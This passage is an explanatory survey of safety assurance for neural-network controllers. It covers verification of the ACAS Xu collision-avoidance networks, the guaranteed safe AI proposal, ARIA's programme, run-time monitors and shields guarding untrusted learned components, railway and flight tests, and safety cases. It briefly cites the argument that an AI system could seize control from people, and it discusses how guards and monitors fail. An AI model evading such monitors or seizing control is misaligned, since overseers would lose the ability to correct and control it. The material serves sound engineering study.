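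Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks keep two aircraft apart over the system's whole operating range. That range includes distances up to 60,760 feet, speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second for the other aircraft, called the intruder. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision.

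The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. The aircraft carrying the system also flies at constant speed. It receives one advisory per second and follows it exactly and at once, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. A real system would also have to cope with pilot delay, noise and an intruder that manoeuvres, but a system that fails in the simple case isn't safe under a harder set of conditions that includes that case.

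Bak and Tran avoid analysing the inside of the networks by rounding the state to a grid before each network runs. The networks then receive only finitely many inputs, so a computer can run them on every input and record the advisories. The method works for networks of any size or structure, as long as there are few inputs.

The search runs backwards from the collisions. It divides the unsafe states into small regions, using steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With the five possible previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, this makes 1,267,200 regions. For each one, the program takes the last advisory as given and calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It runs the networks on those earlier states and discards every state in which they would have issued a different advisory. Then it goes back another second from the states that remain.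 If none remain, no path leads to that collision. If the search gets back to a distance beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

It usually found such a path in less than a minute. Because the path belonged to the system with rounding, Bak and Tran replayed the starting state on the original networks, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. They describe four of these encounters:

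- One's own aircraft is slow and the intruder fast. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the near collision still happens.
- The intruder approaches from behind, and one's own aircraft is already moving away from its path. The system orders a turn that brings the aircraft back into the path.
- One's own aircraft flies at 964.1 feet per second, and the encounter begins 75 seconds before the two lose vertical separation.
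- The intruder flies at only 390.1 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

The last switch happens when the angle to the intruder jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

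Properties of single networks had not ruled out any of this. The property that forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead allows a turn in either direction, including one into the intruder's path. Each advisory also determines which network runs next, so a long encounter can pass through several networks. A claim about one input at a time doesn't cover a jump between two successive inputs.

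Random simulation can find some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each kind of vertical motion. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. One's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those near collisions, so the simulations missed the case at 964 feet per second.

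How much these cases matter depends partly on how often they occur in real traffic. Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by counting near collisions in simulated traffic with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions and causes a few scores well, and someone could reasonably prefer it to no system. But the comparison doesn't show the encounter in which the system steers a departing aircraft back into danger, which an engineer might be able to fix if they knew about it.

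Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounding is safe when one's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, though it is unsafe between 950 and 1,000. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The system is also safe when one's own aircraft flies at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the speeds earlier researchers had used in a proof for a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. A proof at that one pair of speeds could not rule out collisions at others. These safety results apply only to the version with rounding, although a manufacturer could install the rounding step in the aircraft too.

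### When the sensor is a camera

If the sensors are perfect, the aircraft's positions determine the networks' inputs. When a camera supplies the inputs, the environment model must also specify the image the camera produces in each state, and no equation gives that image for, say, a taxiway in afternoon light.

The generator for the taxiing aircraft takes the place of the missing equation. Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University trained it on pictures from a flight simulator.

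To analyze the steering and the aircraft's motion together, they divide the possible offsets and headings into small cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering command over every image the generator can produce there. The equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft can enter next. Repeating this from the starting cells shows whether the aircraft can leave the pavement.

The result still covers only images that the generator can produce, and these may not include fog, wet concrete or the noise of a real camera. A generator that produces unrealistic images can also make a good controller look unsafe. An engineer can test the generator by taking new photographs and searching for inputs that reproduce them. If no input closely reproduces a photograph, the generator has a gap, but finding matches for a thousand photographs doesn't show that the next one will have a match.

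For the train, the generator would have to produce every picture of a person on the track. The specification "never touch a person" doesn't require defining a person in pixels, but the environment model does.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The yearly competition ARCH-COMP tests tools that analyse closed loops with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, which won the competition for networks alone, to moving machines. The table shows the best result any tool achieved on each of the 12 benchmarks.

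| Benchmark | Requirement | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | Proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | Stay within limits for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | Proved for all three |
| Simple car model | Reach a target within 10 s | Proved |
| Climb and descent advisories | Avoid a near mid-air collision for 10 s | Depends on the descent rate and the pilot |
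| Single pendulum | Keep the angle within limits from 0.5 to 1 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | Keep angles and speeds within limits | One proved, one refuted |
| Aeroplane | Keep sideways position and angles within limits for 2 s | Refuted |
| Rotating rigid body | Avoid an unsafe set of states for 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Reach a set height and hold it, over 5 s | Proved |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | Proved for both |
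| Cart balancing a pole | Stand almost still from 8 to 10 s | Proved only for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | Unsolved |

The networks in these problems are small. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, while verifiers of single networks handle one with 138 million parameters. The difficulty probably comes partly from the repeated interaction between network and machine. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to track the set of possible states through 500 runs of the network, and each run can add to the overestimate of that set. CORA solved this benchmark only with each of the four starting ranges shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

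The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools proved and refuted essentially the same instances. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. How engineers train a controller can matter more than which tool they use. CORA needed 412 seconds for the robot controller with standard training and about two seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states.

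Two of the results show how much a verdict depends on the environment model. Three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its requirement when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Immrax, which models the network as acting continuously, found a violation. In the benchmark with climb and descent advisories, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the same networks avoid a near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle option, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst.

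### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of proof from pendulums to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- A world model, their term for the environment model, describes mathematically how the system affects everything relevant to safety. Where possible it should err on the side of including too many outcomes.
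- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after the public has deliberated about acceptable risks.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

They rank the possible versions of each part. The weakest world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Models that describe causes and effects in a form that human experts have fully audited are better, and models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics are better still. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Only verifiers that can bound what remains unchecked, or the probability of failure, count as giving a strong guarantee.

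They argue that tests alone are not enough, partly because the surroundings may change in response to the system. A car that drives a million miles without trouble has probably shown a low failure rate on those roads. But if other drivers learn that such cars always give way and start to cut in, that rate may no longer hold. A world model could include these aggressive drivers before anyone meets them on the road.

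For a self-driving car, they propose a rulebook with priorities as the specification. The world model would describe the rest of the car, other road users, the weather and the road. Some of these descriptions would come from experts and others from data. If the car encountered a situation outside the modelled scenarios, a backup system would keep the car to a smaller set of core rules.

### Objections to the world model and the specification

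Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for an open environment. The model has to include everything that might really happen, yet exclude enough that something can still be proved. In an online discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that models can do both, and a reader asks how one would set sound limits on human psychology.

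Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex, and they give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof over $n$ steps still gives safety with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

This is valid, but it requires an extremely accurate model. At 25 images per second, the train's network runs 90,000 times an hour. To keep the chance of failure below $10^{-9}$ per hour by this formula, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-14}$, which is too small for any experiment to measure. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a disaster, but improving it requires knowing which errors are harmless.

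Their second reply is that an AI system could seize control from people only by making complicated plans that work reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This may be right about the systems they fear most, but it doesn't apply to the train, because the train's network can kill someone without planning anything.

The third reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an assessor can challenge a written assumption. But some strategies need stronger assumptions than others. A trial on a real railway line doesn't need an equation for how a person in a grey coat appears on camera, because the camera records real images. It assumes only that future conditions will resemble those of the trial.

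The objection about specifications is that nobody can define harm. If engineers use a measurable substitute, a capable system may satisfy it and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is hard to define for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, but reply that narrower systems allow narrower definitions. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also require people to formalise what they want, and that AI could help draft specifications and find cases where two drafts conflict.

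For vehicles and aircraft, the reply about narrower definitions seems right. "Less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude" leaves out much of what people mean by harm, but it was precise enough to expose the ACAS Xu collisions. Medicine is harder. The proposal gives the example of a system specified to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, with a model of the human body as its world model. That specification is a goal that nobody could yet give to a verifier.

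Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can itself set a limit on the probability of harm, in reply to the charge that the proposal's advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Some criticism therefore addresses a stronger claim than the proposal makes.

### How far the projects have come

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to develop specialised AI systems and show that they could control physical and business operations under mathematical guarantees.

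ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the abilities the programme had meant to fund. ARIA cancelled that work and moved its £18 million to software tools for building models and checking proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems but let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that an international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

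One project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, continued. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply process and identified promising applications. In mid-2026 it was still working with companies to build and test them. ARIA is putting new money into cybersecurity, where it funds teams to write critical software with machine-checked proofs.

This change doesn't refute the proposal, and ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to model physical systems. But it postpones the programme's hardest test. Proofs about software are easier because people designed the environment it runs in. Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified software withstood determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Those proofs covered the software's behaviour and didn't require a mathematical model of what a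 camera might see.

### What could validate an environment model

The proof about the downhill train holds if the slope adds at most 0.2 metres per second squared. If the slope can add 0.3, the barrier at 18 no longer works, because the network's braking there is only 0.25, though a barrier at 19.5 still does. If the slope can add 0.4, the train can reach 20, so no barrier exists. The original proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to a track that matches its model.

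Engineers can check part of such a model directly by surveying the slope along the whole line and testing a train's brakes in rain and with worn pads. They can then compare recorded journeys with the model's predictions. For each second, they subtract the network's command from the measured acceleration and check that the remainder lies between 0 and 0.2. One reliable measurement outside that range refutes the model. Many measurements inside it support the model for similar conditions but don't prove it, so here too an argument that starts with a proof ends up relying on a sample.

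When a measurement falls outside the model's range, the obvious remedy is to widen the range. A wider range is more likely to include what really happens, but it makes the proof harder and eventually impossible, as the numbers for the slope show. For gradients and brakes, there is often a range wide enough to be realistic and narrow enough to permit a proof. It is much less clear that one exists for everything a camera might see or a road user might do.

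Some researchers hope to learn the model from data and measure its error at the same time. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes systems that keep refining a predictive model along with a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. But a small average error would not be enough, because a model that predicts ordinary journeys almost perfectly may still be wrong in the few seconds before an accident. In a review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that nobody can infer safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors anywhere from observation to action can lead to unsafe decisions.

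The remaining option is to keep checking the model while the machine runs. Dalrymple and colleagues include such checks in their design for a self-driving car, as does Ammann's plan. The critic who called the proposal's claims risible supports run-time checks but thinks they would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. They would be pointless with an unconditional guarantee, but a guarantee that depends on a model needs a way to detect when the model is wrong. If the train gains speed faster than the network's command and the steepest modelled slope could produce, the proof no longer applies, and something other than the network has to apply the brakes.

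## Guarding a learned component that is not trusted

A mechanism that brakes the train when the network's proof no longer applies can be far simpler than the network, because it doesn't have to drive. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) build a general approach to safety on this idea in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that nobody can currently justify high confidence in a learned component, so engineers should trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems they know how to assure.

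Tests alone can't confirm that a design meets the strictest safety targets. Engineers also have to understand the design well enough to explain why it contains few faults, and nobody understands a neural network that well. The remaining option is to accept that the network will make errors and to prevent them from causing harm. Industry has long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin similarly.

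Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which tries to make the component itself deserve confidence through careful training, testing and analysis. The proofs about networks described earlier belong to the trustworthiness perspective. Bloomfield and Rushby regard guaranteed safe AI as speculative. A defender of trustworthiness can answer that a guard protects only against hazards that somebody foresaw and could describe simply, while a better network makes fewer errors of every kind. Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree. They welcome better networks and expect most designs to mix the two approaches, but they don't count good behaviour as assurance unless someone can justify a limit on how often the component fails.

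### Switching to a trusted controller

The standard design for guarding an untrusted learned component is the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes it as two controllers running in parallel. One performs well but is hard to verify, and may be a neural network. The other is a conservative fallback that engineers have developed meticulously. A monitor, often called a run-time monitor because it works while the machine operates, decides which controller is in command.

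To find the switching condition, the designer first defines the safe states, such as those in which a car is not touching anything. If the monitor switched only when the car was about to leave this set, the fallback might act too late. So the designer finds a smaller set, the recovery region, from which the fallback can always keep the car safe, and the monitor switches at the edge of that region. This edge resembles the boundary of a barrier certificate, except that the proof concerns only the fallback, so nobody has to analyse the network, whatever it commands.

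Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. The fallback brakes at $a$ metres per second squared after a delay of $\tau$ seconds. The car can still stop in time if

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the right side is $10 + 40 = 50$ metres. The monitor must therefore act at 50 metres, even if the network outputs high confidence that the car can steer round the obstacle. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, the car moves two metres between checks, so the threshold must be 52 metres. The assumed values must also be correct. On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 metres per second squared, a car whose monitor acts at 50 metres hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

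Airliners use a related arrangement. Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

In traditional Simplex, once the monitor switches to the fallback, the fallback keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets control return to the network and retrains it during operation, so that it should need the fallback less often. The paper's case studies include a ground rover among obstacles and a controller for an artificial pancreas, where a permanent switch to a cautious mode would treat the patient poorly.

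### Correcting actions and checking evidence

A shield leaves the network in control but checks each action it outputs, passing on the safe ones and blocking or changing the others. In the braking example, a shield could work as a speed limit that depends on the distance to the obstacle. Solving the formula for $v$ gives a limit of 20 metres per second at 50 metres and 15 at 30 metres. If the network outputs a speed of 18 metres per second at 30 metres, the shield allows only 15. The car slows gradually while the network continues to steer.

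Jackson and colleagues propose an architecture called certified control, in which the main controller must send a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the claim that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so a faulty controller can select readings but can't invent them. A small program then checks whether the selected readings justify the action. Like the search for barrier certificates, this approach relies on a certificate being easier to check than to find.

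Their example uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In falling snow, many pulses bounce off snowflakes, and separating these from real obstacles takes complicated software. Certified control leaves that work to the untrusted controller, which removes the readings it attributes to snow and puts the rest in the certificate. The checker then tests three things:

- Every reading lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
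- The readings reach across the full width and height of the lane.
- Neighbouring readings are close enough together that no obstacle above a set size could fit between them.

A pulse that returns from far away must have had a clear path, so enough such pulses close together show that no large obstacle is near. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and removes the branch's readings, it leaves a gap between the remaining pulses, and the checker rejects the certificate.

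The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted certificates when the lane was clear behind the confetti. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the checker did not let the car continue. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and they proved the checker correct by hand. The guarantee covers only obstacles above a minimum width and height, so the checker could miss a tall, very thin pole. It also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size.

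### When the guard relies on the same perception

The Simplex calculation assumed that the distance $d$ was correct. In a self-driving car, that distance usually comes from a learned component that interprets the camera images. If this component misses the obstacle and the monitor relies on its output, the monitor receives no distance below 50 metres and never acts. The car hits the obstacle at 20 metres per second, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as their designers proved they would. If the component detects the obstacle only at 30 metres, the monitor triggers braking at once, but the car travels 10 metres during the delay. Braking over the remaining 20 metres slows it only to about 14 metres per second before it hits the obstacle.

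This is the main weakness of guarding, and Bloomfield and Rushby give it a lot of attention. They separate systems whose guards use no learned component from those whose guards depend on one, usually for perception. Only the first kind can give strong assurance. The table shows how they judge some possible designs.

| Design | Judgement of Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and control, no guard | Not assured |
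| The same, with a conventional guard that has its own simple perception | Can be assured, but its interventions may be too crude for a car |
| A conventional guard that uses the network's perception | Engineers can verify the guard's software, but can't assure the system |
| As above, with several different perception systems combined | Weak assurance |
| As above, plus a conventional emergency guard | Can be assured, and the emergency guard should have to act less often |

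An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is easy to guard. A conventional navigation system supplies its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge. Neither has to recognise anything in an image. Designers can sometimes make a harder system easy to guard by changing where or how it operates. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track needs much less perception than one in traffic.

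When the guard has to recognise things, designers may give it different sensors or a different network, hoping the two won't fail together. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for any perception system. If the guard misses a tenth of the obstacles that the network misses, both fail once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence at this level. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi, and they doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

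A guard can also use a simpler description of the scene than the main system needs. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian pushing a bicycle more than five seconds before the car hit and killed her. The software kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety system could treat everything it detects as an unspecified object with a generous margin around it. Such a guard might have handled the Arizona case better, since it wouldn't have had to classify her. It wouldn't help with an object that the sensors failed to detect.

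### Railway tests

German researchers have tested shields and certificate checkers on a network that recognises signs in a shunting yard, where locomotives rearrange freight wagons. The "stop" and "proceed" signs differ mainly in the angle of their pattern. In *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) wrote a checker that uses conventional image processing to find two matching shapes where the network reports a sign, and rejects the report if their angle doesn't fit the reported sign. They tested it with three versions of the network on 45,472 images, made by pasting altered pictures of signs onto frames from train journeys.

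| Network size (parameters) | Wrong reports, without and with the checker | Correct reports, without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 |
| 11.2 million | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 |
| 25.9 million | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 |

The checker removed nearly every wrong report, but also rejected 9% to 19% of the correct ones. Roßbach and Leuschel report that recall, the share of real signs that the system finds, falls only from 0.71 to 0.66 for the smallest network, but they appear not to have counted the rejected correct reports as missed signs. Measured against all 74,935 signs in the images, the share that the system correctly reports falls from 54% to 44%. The checker also can't recover signs that the network never reports.

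If these rejections make a locomotive ignore a real "proceed" sign, it waits unnecessarily, but if they make it ignore a real "stop" sign, it may collide with something. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) had already shown how this can happen in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*. They connected a real network and an earlier version of the checker to a mathematical model of the yard. In some simulations they added a shield that used a map of the signal positions to ignore signs reported anywhere else and to stop the train if the network reported nothing where a signal should be. They ran each combination 500 times.

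| Guards | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Shield and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The unguarded train had a perfect safety record because it hardly moved. The network soon detected a stop signal that wasn't there, and the train stopped. Gruteser and colleagues measured distance travelled for this reason. Any safety figure for a guard should come with a similar measure of whether the machine still does its job.

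Adding the checker to the shield raised the number of dangerous runs from 86 to 185. In some of these runs, the network first correctly reported a "proceed" signal, so the shield let the train proceed. The signal then changed to "stop", and the network reported that correctly too, but the checker rejected the report and the train drove on. When the researchers let reports of stop signals bypass the checker, the share of safe runs rose to 80.4%. The percentages are weak evidence about real trains, since the simulation drew random video frames and changed the yard very often. But the interaction between the guards is a real design problem, because each guard worked as intended and the two together were less safe than the shield alone.

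The French company CLEARSY has designed a checker to establish whether the track ahead is clear. Henon (2025) presented the work for the International Union of Railways in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*. A learned network uses the image from one camera to propose where the track runs. A separate safety controller, which contains no learned component, searches for rails along that path in the image from a second camera. It then checks that the two lines it finds could be rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with plausible curves and slopes, and calculates how far they extend. The reported clear distance must never exceed the real one.

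Henon, in CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), claims that safety then depends only on the controller, so the network can be mediocre. The team trained the network on 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached only about 90% accuracy. Henon reports no error rates for the controller and calls the system a proof of concept. Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, describes continuing work to develop the controller with the B method, which derives software from a mathematical specification with proofs, and notes that it doesn't address the full certification process.

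The design solves the problem of shared perception better than most, because the controller examines a separate image with conventional methods. Its safety argument still depends on the empirical claim that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart, which is doubtful. If the camera is three metres above the track, an adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide who stands midway between the rails hides no part of either rail. A controller that checks only the rails, as Henon describes it, could report clear track beyond that person. Checking the space between the rails as well might fix this, but proving that the code matches its specification would not reveal the problem.

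### Flight tests

Aviation engineers call this kind of guarding run-time assurance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that it is attractive for certification because the surrounding architecture can keep any unexpected behavior by the learned component from affecting safety.

Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of unmanned aircraft meant for cities. The safety functions run independently of an unassured autopilot. They assess risk during the flight and, if necessary, start a contingency action automatically or through a pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applies the same approach to neural networks trained to inspect a spacecraft, with drones standing in for the spacecraft.

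*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a plan for a more demanding test, in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The guard prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. In some of the planned flights, a scripted controller replaces the network, which makes sense because a script can deliberately steer towards a limit, while a good network might seldom trigger the guard. The plan also restricts flights to daylight and keeps a human safety pilot ready to take control at any time.

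Such flights can show that a guard works beside an untrusted controller on a real aircraft. They are far too few to measure failure rates as low as aviation's targets, so confidence in the guard still has to come mainly from its design.

### False alarms

A guard that intervenes too often may make the system useless or even dangerous. Suppose the car's monitor checks ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. The car then brakes hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving, possibly with a lorry close behind.

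Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be simple enough to verify while also catching the hazards it should and intervening only when necessary. For example, a simple monitor might brake when more than 10% of the LiDAR readings are close. It would then miss a motorcycle that covers only 8% of them, while heavy snow could trigger it on an empty road. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would solve this, but it would probably be too complicated to verify. Certificates avoid the conflict in this case, but they can cause a different kind of false alarm, because a controller with a bug may fail to produce a valid certificate even when the road is clear.

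Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes gently when the plant approaches a limit, and a highly assured shutdown system acts last. The limitation system is there to make expensive shutdowns rare, and it doesn't have to meet the strictest target. In a car, a second learned system could serve as the limitation system by changing lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, so that the emergency brakes seldom have to act. They also suggest several simple guards for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras that look further ahead with gentler speed control on a motorway. A detector would then have to recognise the current conditions, and engineers would need to assure the detector too.

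### When the fallback is not safe either

The braking example assumes that a stationary car is safe, but a car that has stopped on a level crossing is not. An aircraft in flight can't stop. Emergency braking also deals with only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent side collisions at junctions.

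The fallback can sometimes be a brief, fixed manoeuvre. In Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, the aircraft rolls and then pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). When no fixed manoeuvre is always safe, the monitor can instead accept the network's next command only if it can calculate a safe path from the resulting state. It stores that path, and the aircraft follows it if a later command fails the check.

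Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such checks can replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe, so the fallback can also be a neural network. In their case study, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issue unsafe commands, yet the architecture provably prevents collisions. The proof requires a safe starting state and, like other proofs about closed loops, an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

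The fallback could also be a person. The planned formation flights rely on a safety pilot, and a trained test pilot who expects trouble is probably a good choice. Jackson and colleagues consider it problematic to hand control to an ordinary driver, because people's attention declines when they have little to do. If even an attentive driver needs three seconds to understand the warning and brake, the car travels 60 metres before it begins to slow down, and the monitor must act at 100 metres instead of 50. The sensors then have to recognise the obstacle at twice the distance, where they are more likely to be wrong.

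## Safety cases and what regulators ask for

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. The claim that a driver will understand a guard's warning and brake within three seconds needs evidence from drivers, because engineers can't prove it from the guard's code. The braking distance needs brake trials, and the switching rule needs a proof. People who favour safety cases argue that no single proof or test campaign can be enough, because each relies on assumptions it can't establish, such as the slope limit in the proof about the downhill train. Developers have to write these assumptions down in the safety case so that outsiders can challenge them.

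As Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets goals, and the company has to argue that it meets them. Regulators work this way because detailed rules tend to lag behind the technology in fast-changing industries, as they do with learned components.

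### What a safety case contains

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Each claim has a context, the conditions for which the developers make it. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

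A short safety case for the train with the camera might run like this:

- Claim: the train stops before it reaches a person standing on the track.
- Context: one particular railway line, in daylight, at up to 20 metres per second.
- Argument: the train needs 200 metres to stop, plus 20 metres for a one-second delay. So it is enough that the network detects the person at 220 metres, that the control system applies the brakes within a second, and that the brakes slow the train at 1 metre per second squared.
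- Evidence: tests of the network on photographs of people at 220 metres, a proof about the control software, and brake trials.

Suppose an assessor notices that all the brake trials took place in summer. If wet leaves reduce the braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 270 metres, and the claim fails even though every test result is genuine. The developers can answer this defeater by changing the context to include a lower speed limit in autumn, since at 17 metres per second the train needs about 198 metres on wet leaves. They would find it harder to answer an assessor who asks whether the driver might mistake the brake command for another false alarm and cancel it, because none of the evidence is about the driver.

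### AMLAS and the SMIRK emergency brake

The University of York developed AMLAS, a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. Each stage ends with a piece of the argument, for which AMLAS supplies a fill-in-the-blank pattern. If a later stage reveals a problem, the team repeats the earlier ones.

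*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. Borg and colleagues believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS outside York. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it does, the car brakes at full power.

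Stage 1, scoping, determines which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. SMIRK has a single system requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two ways SMIRK could violate it. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking.

Stage 2 turns the requirements into numbers that a test can check. Hawkins and colleagues want these numbers to reflect danger as well as accuracy, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. For objects that the radar has flagged, SMIRK's requirements include the following:

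- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces no more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

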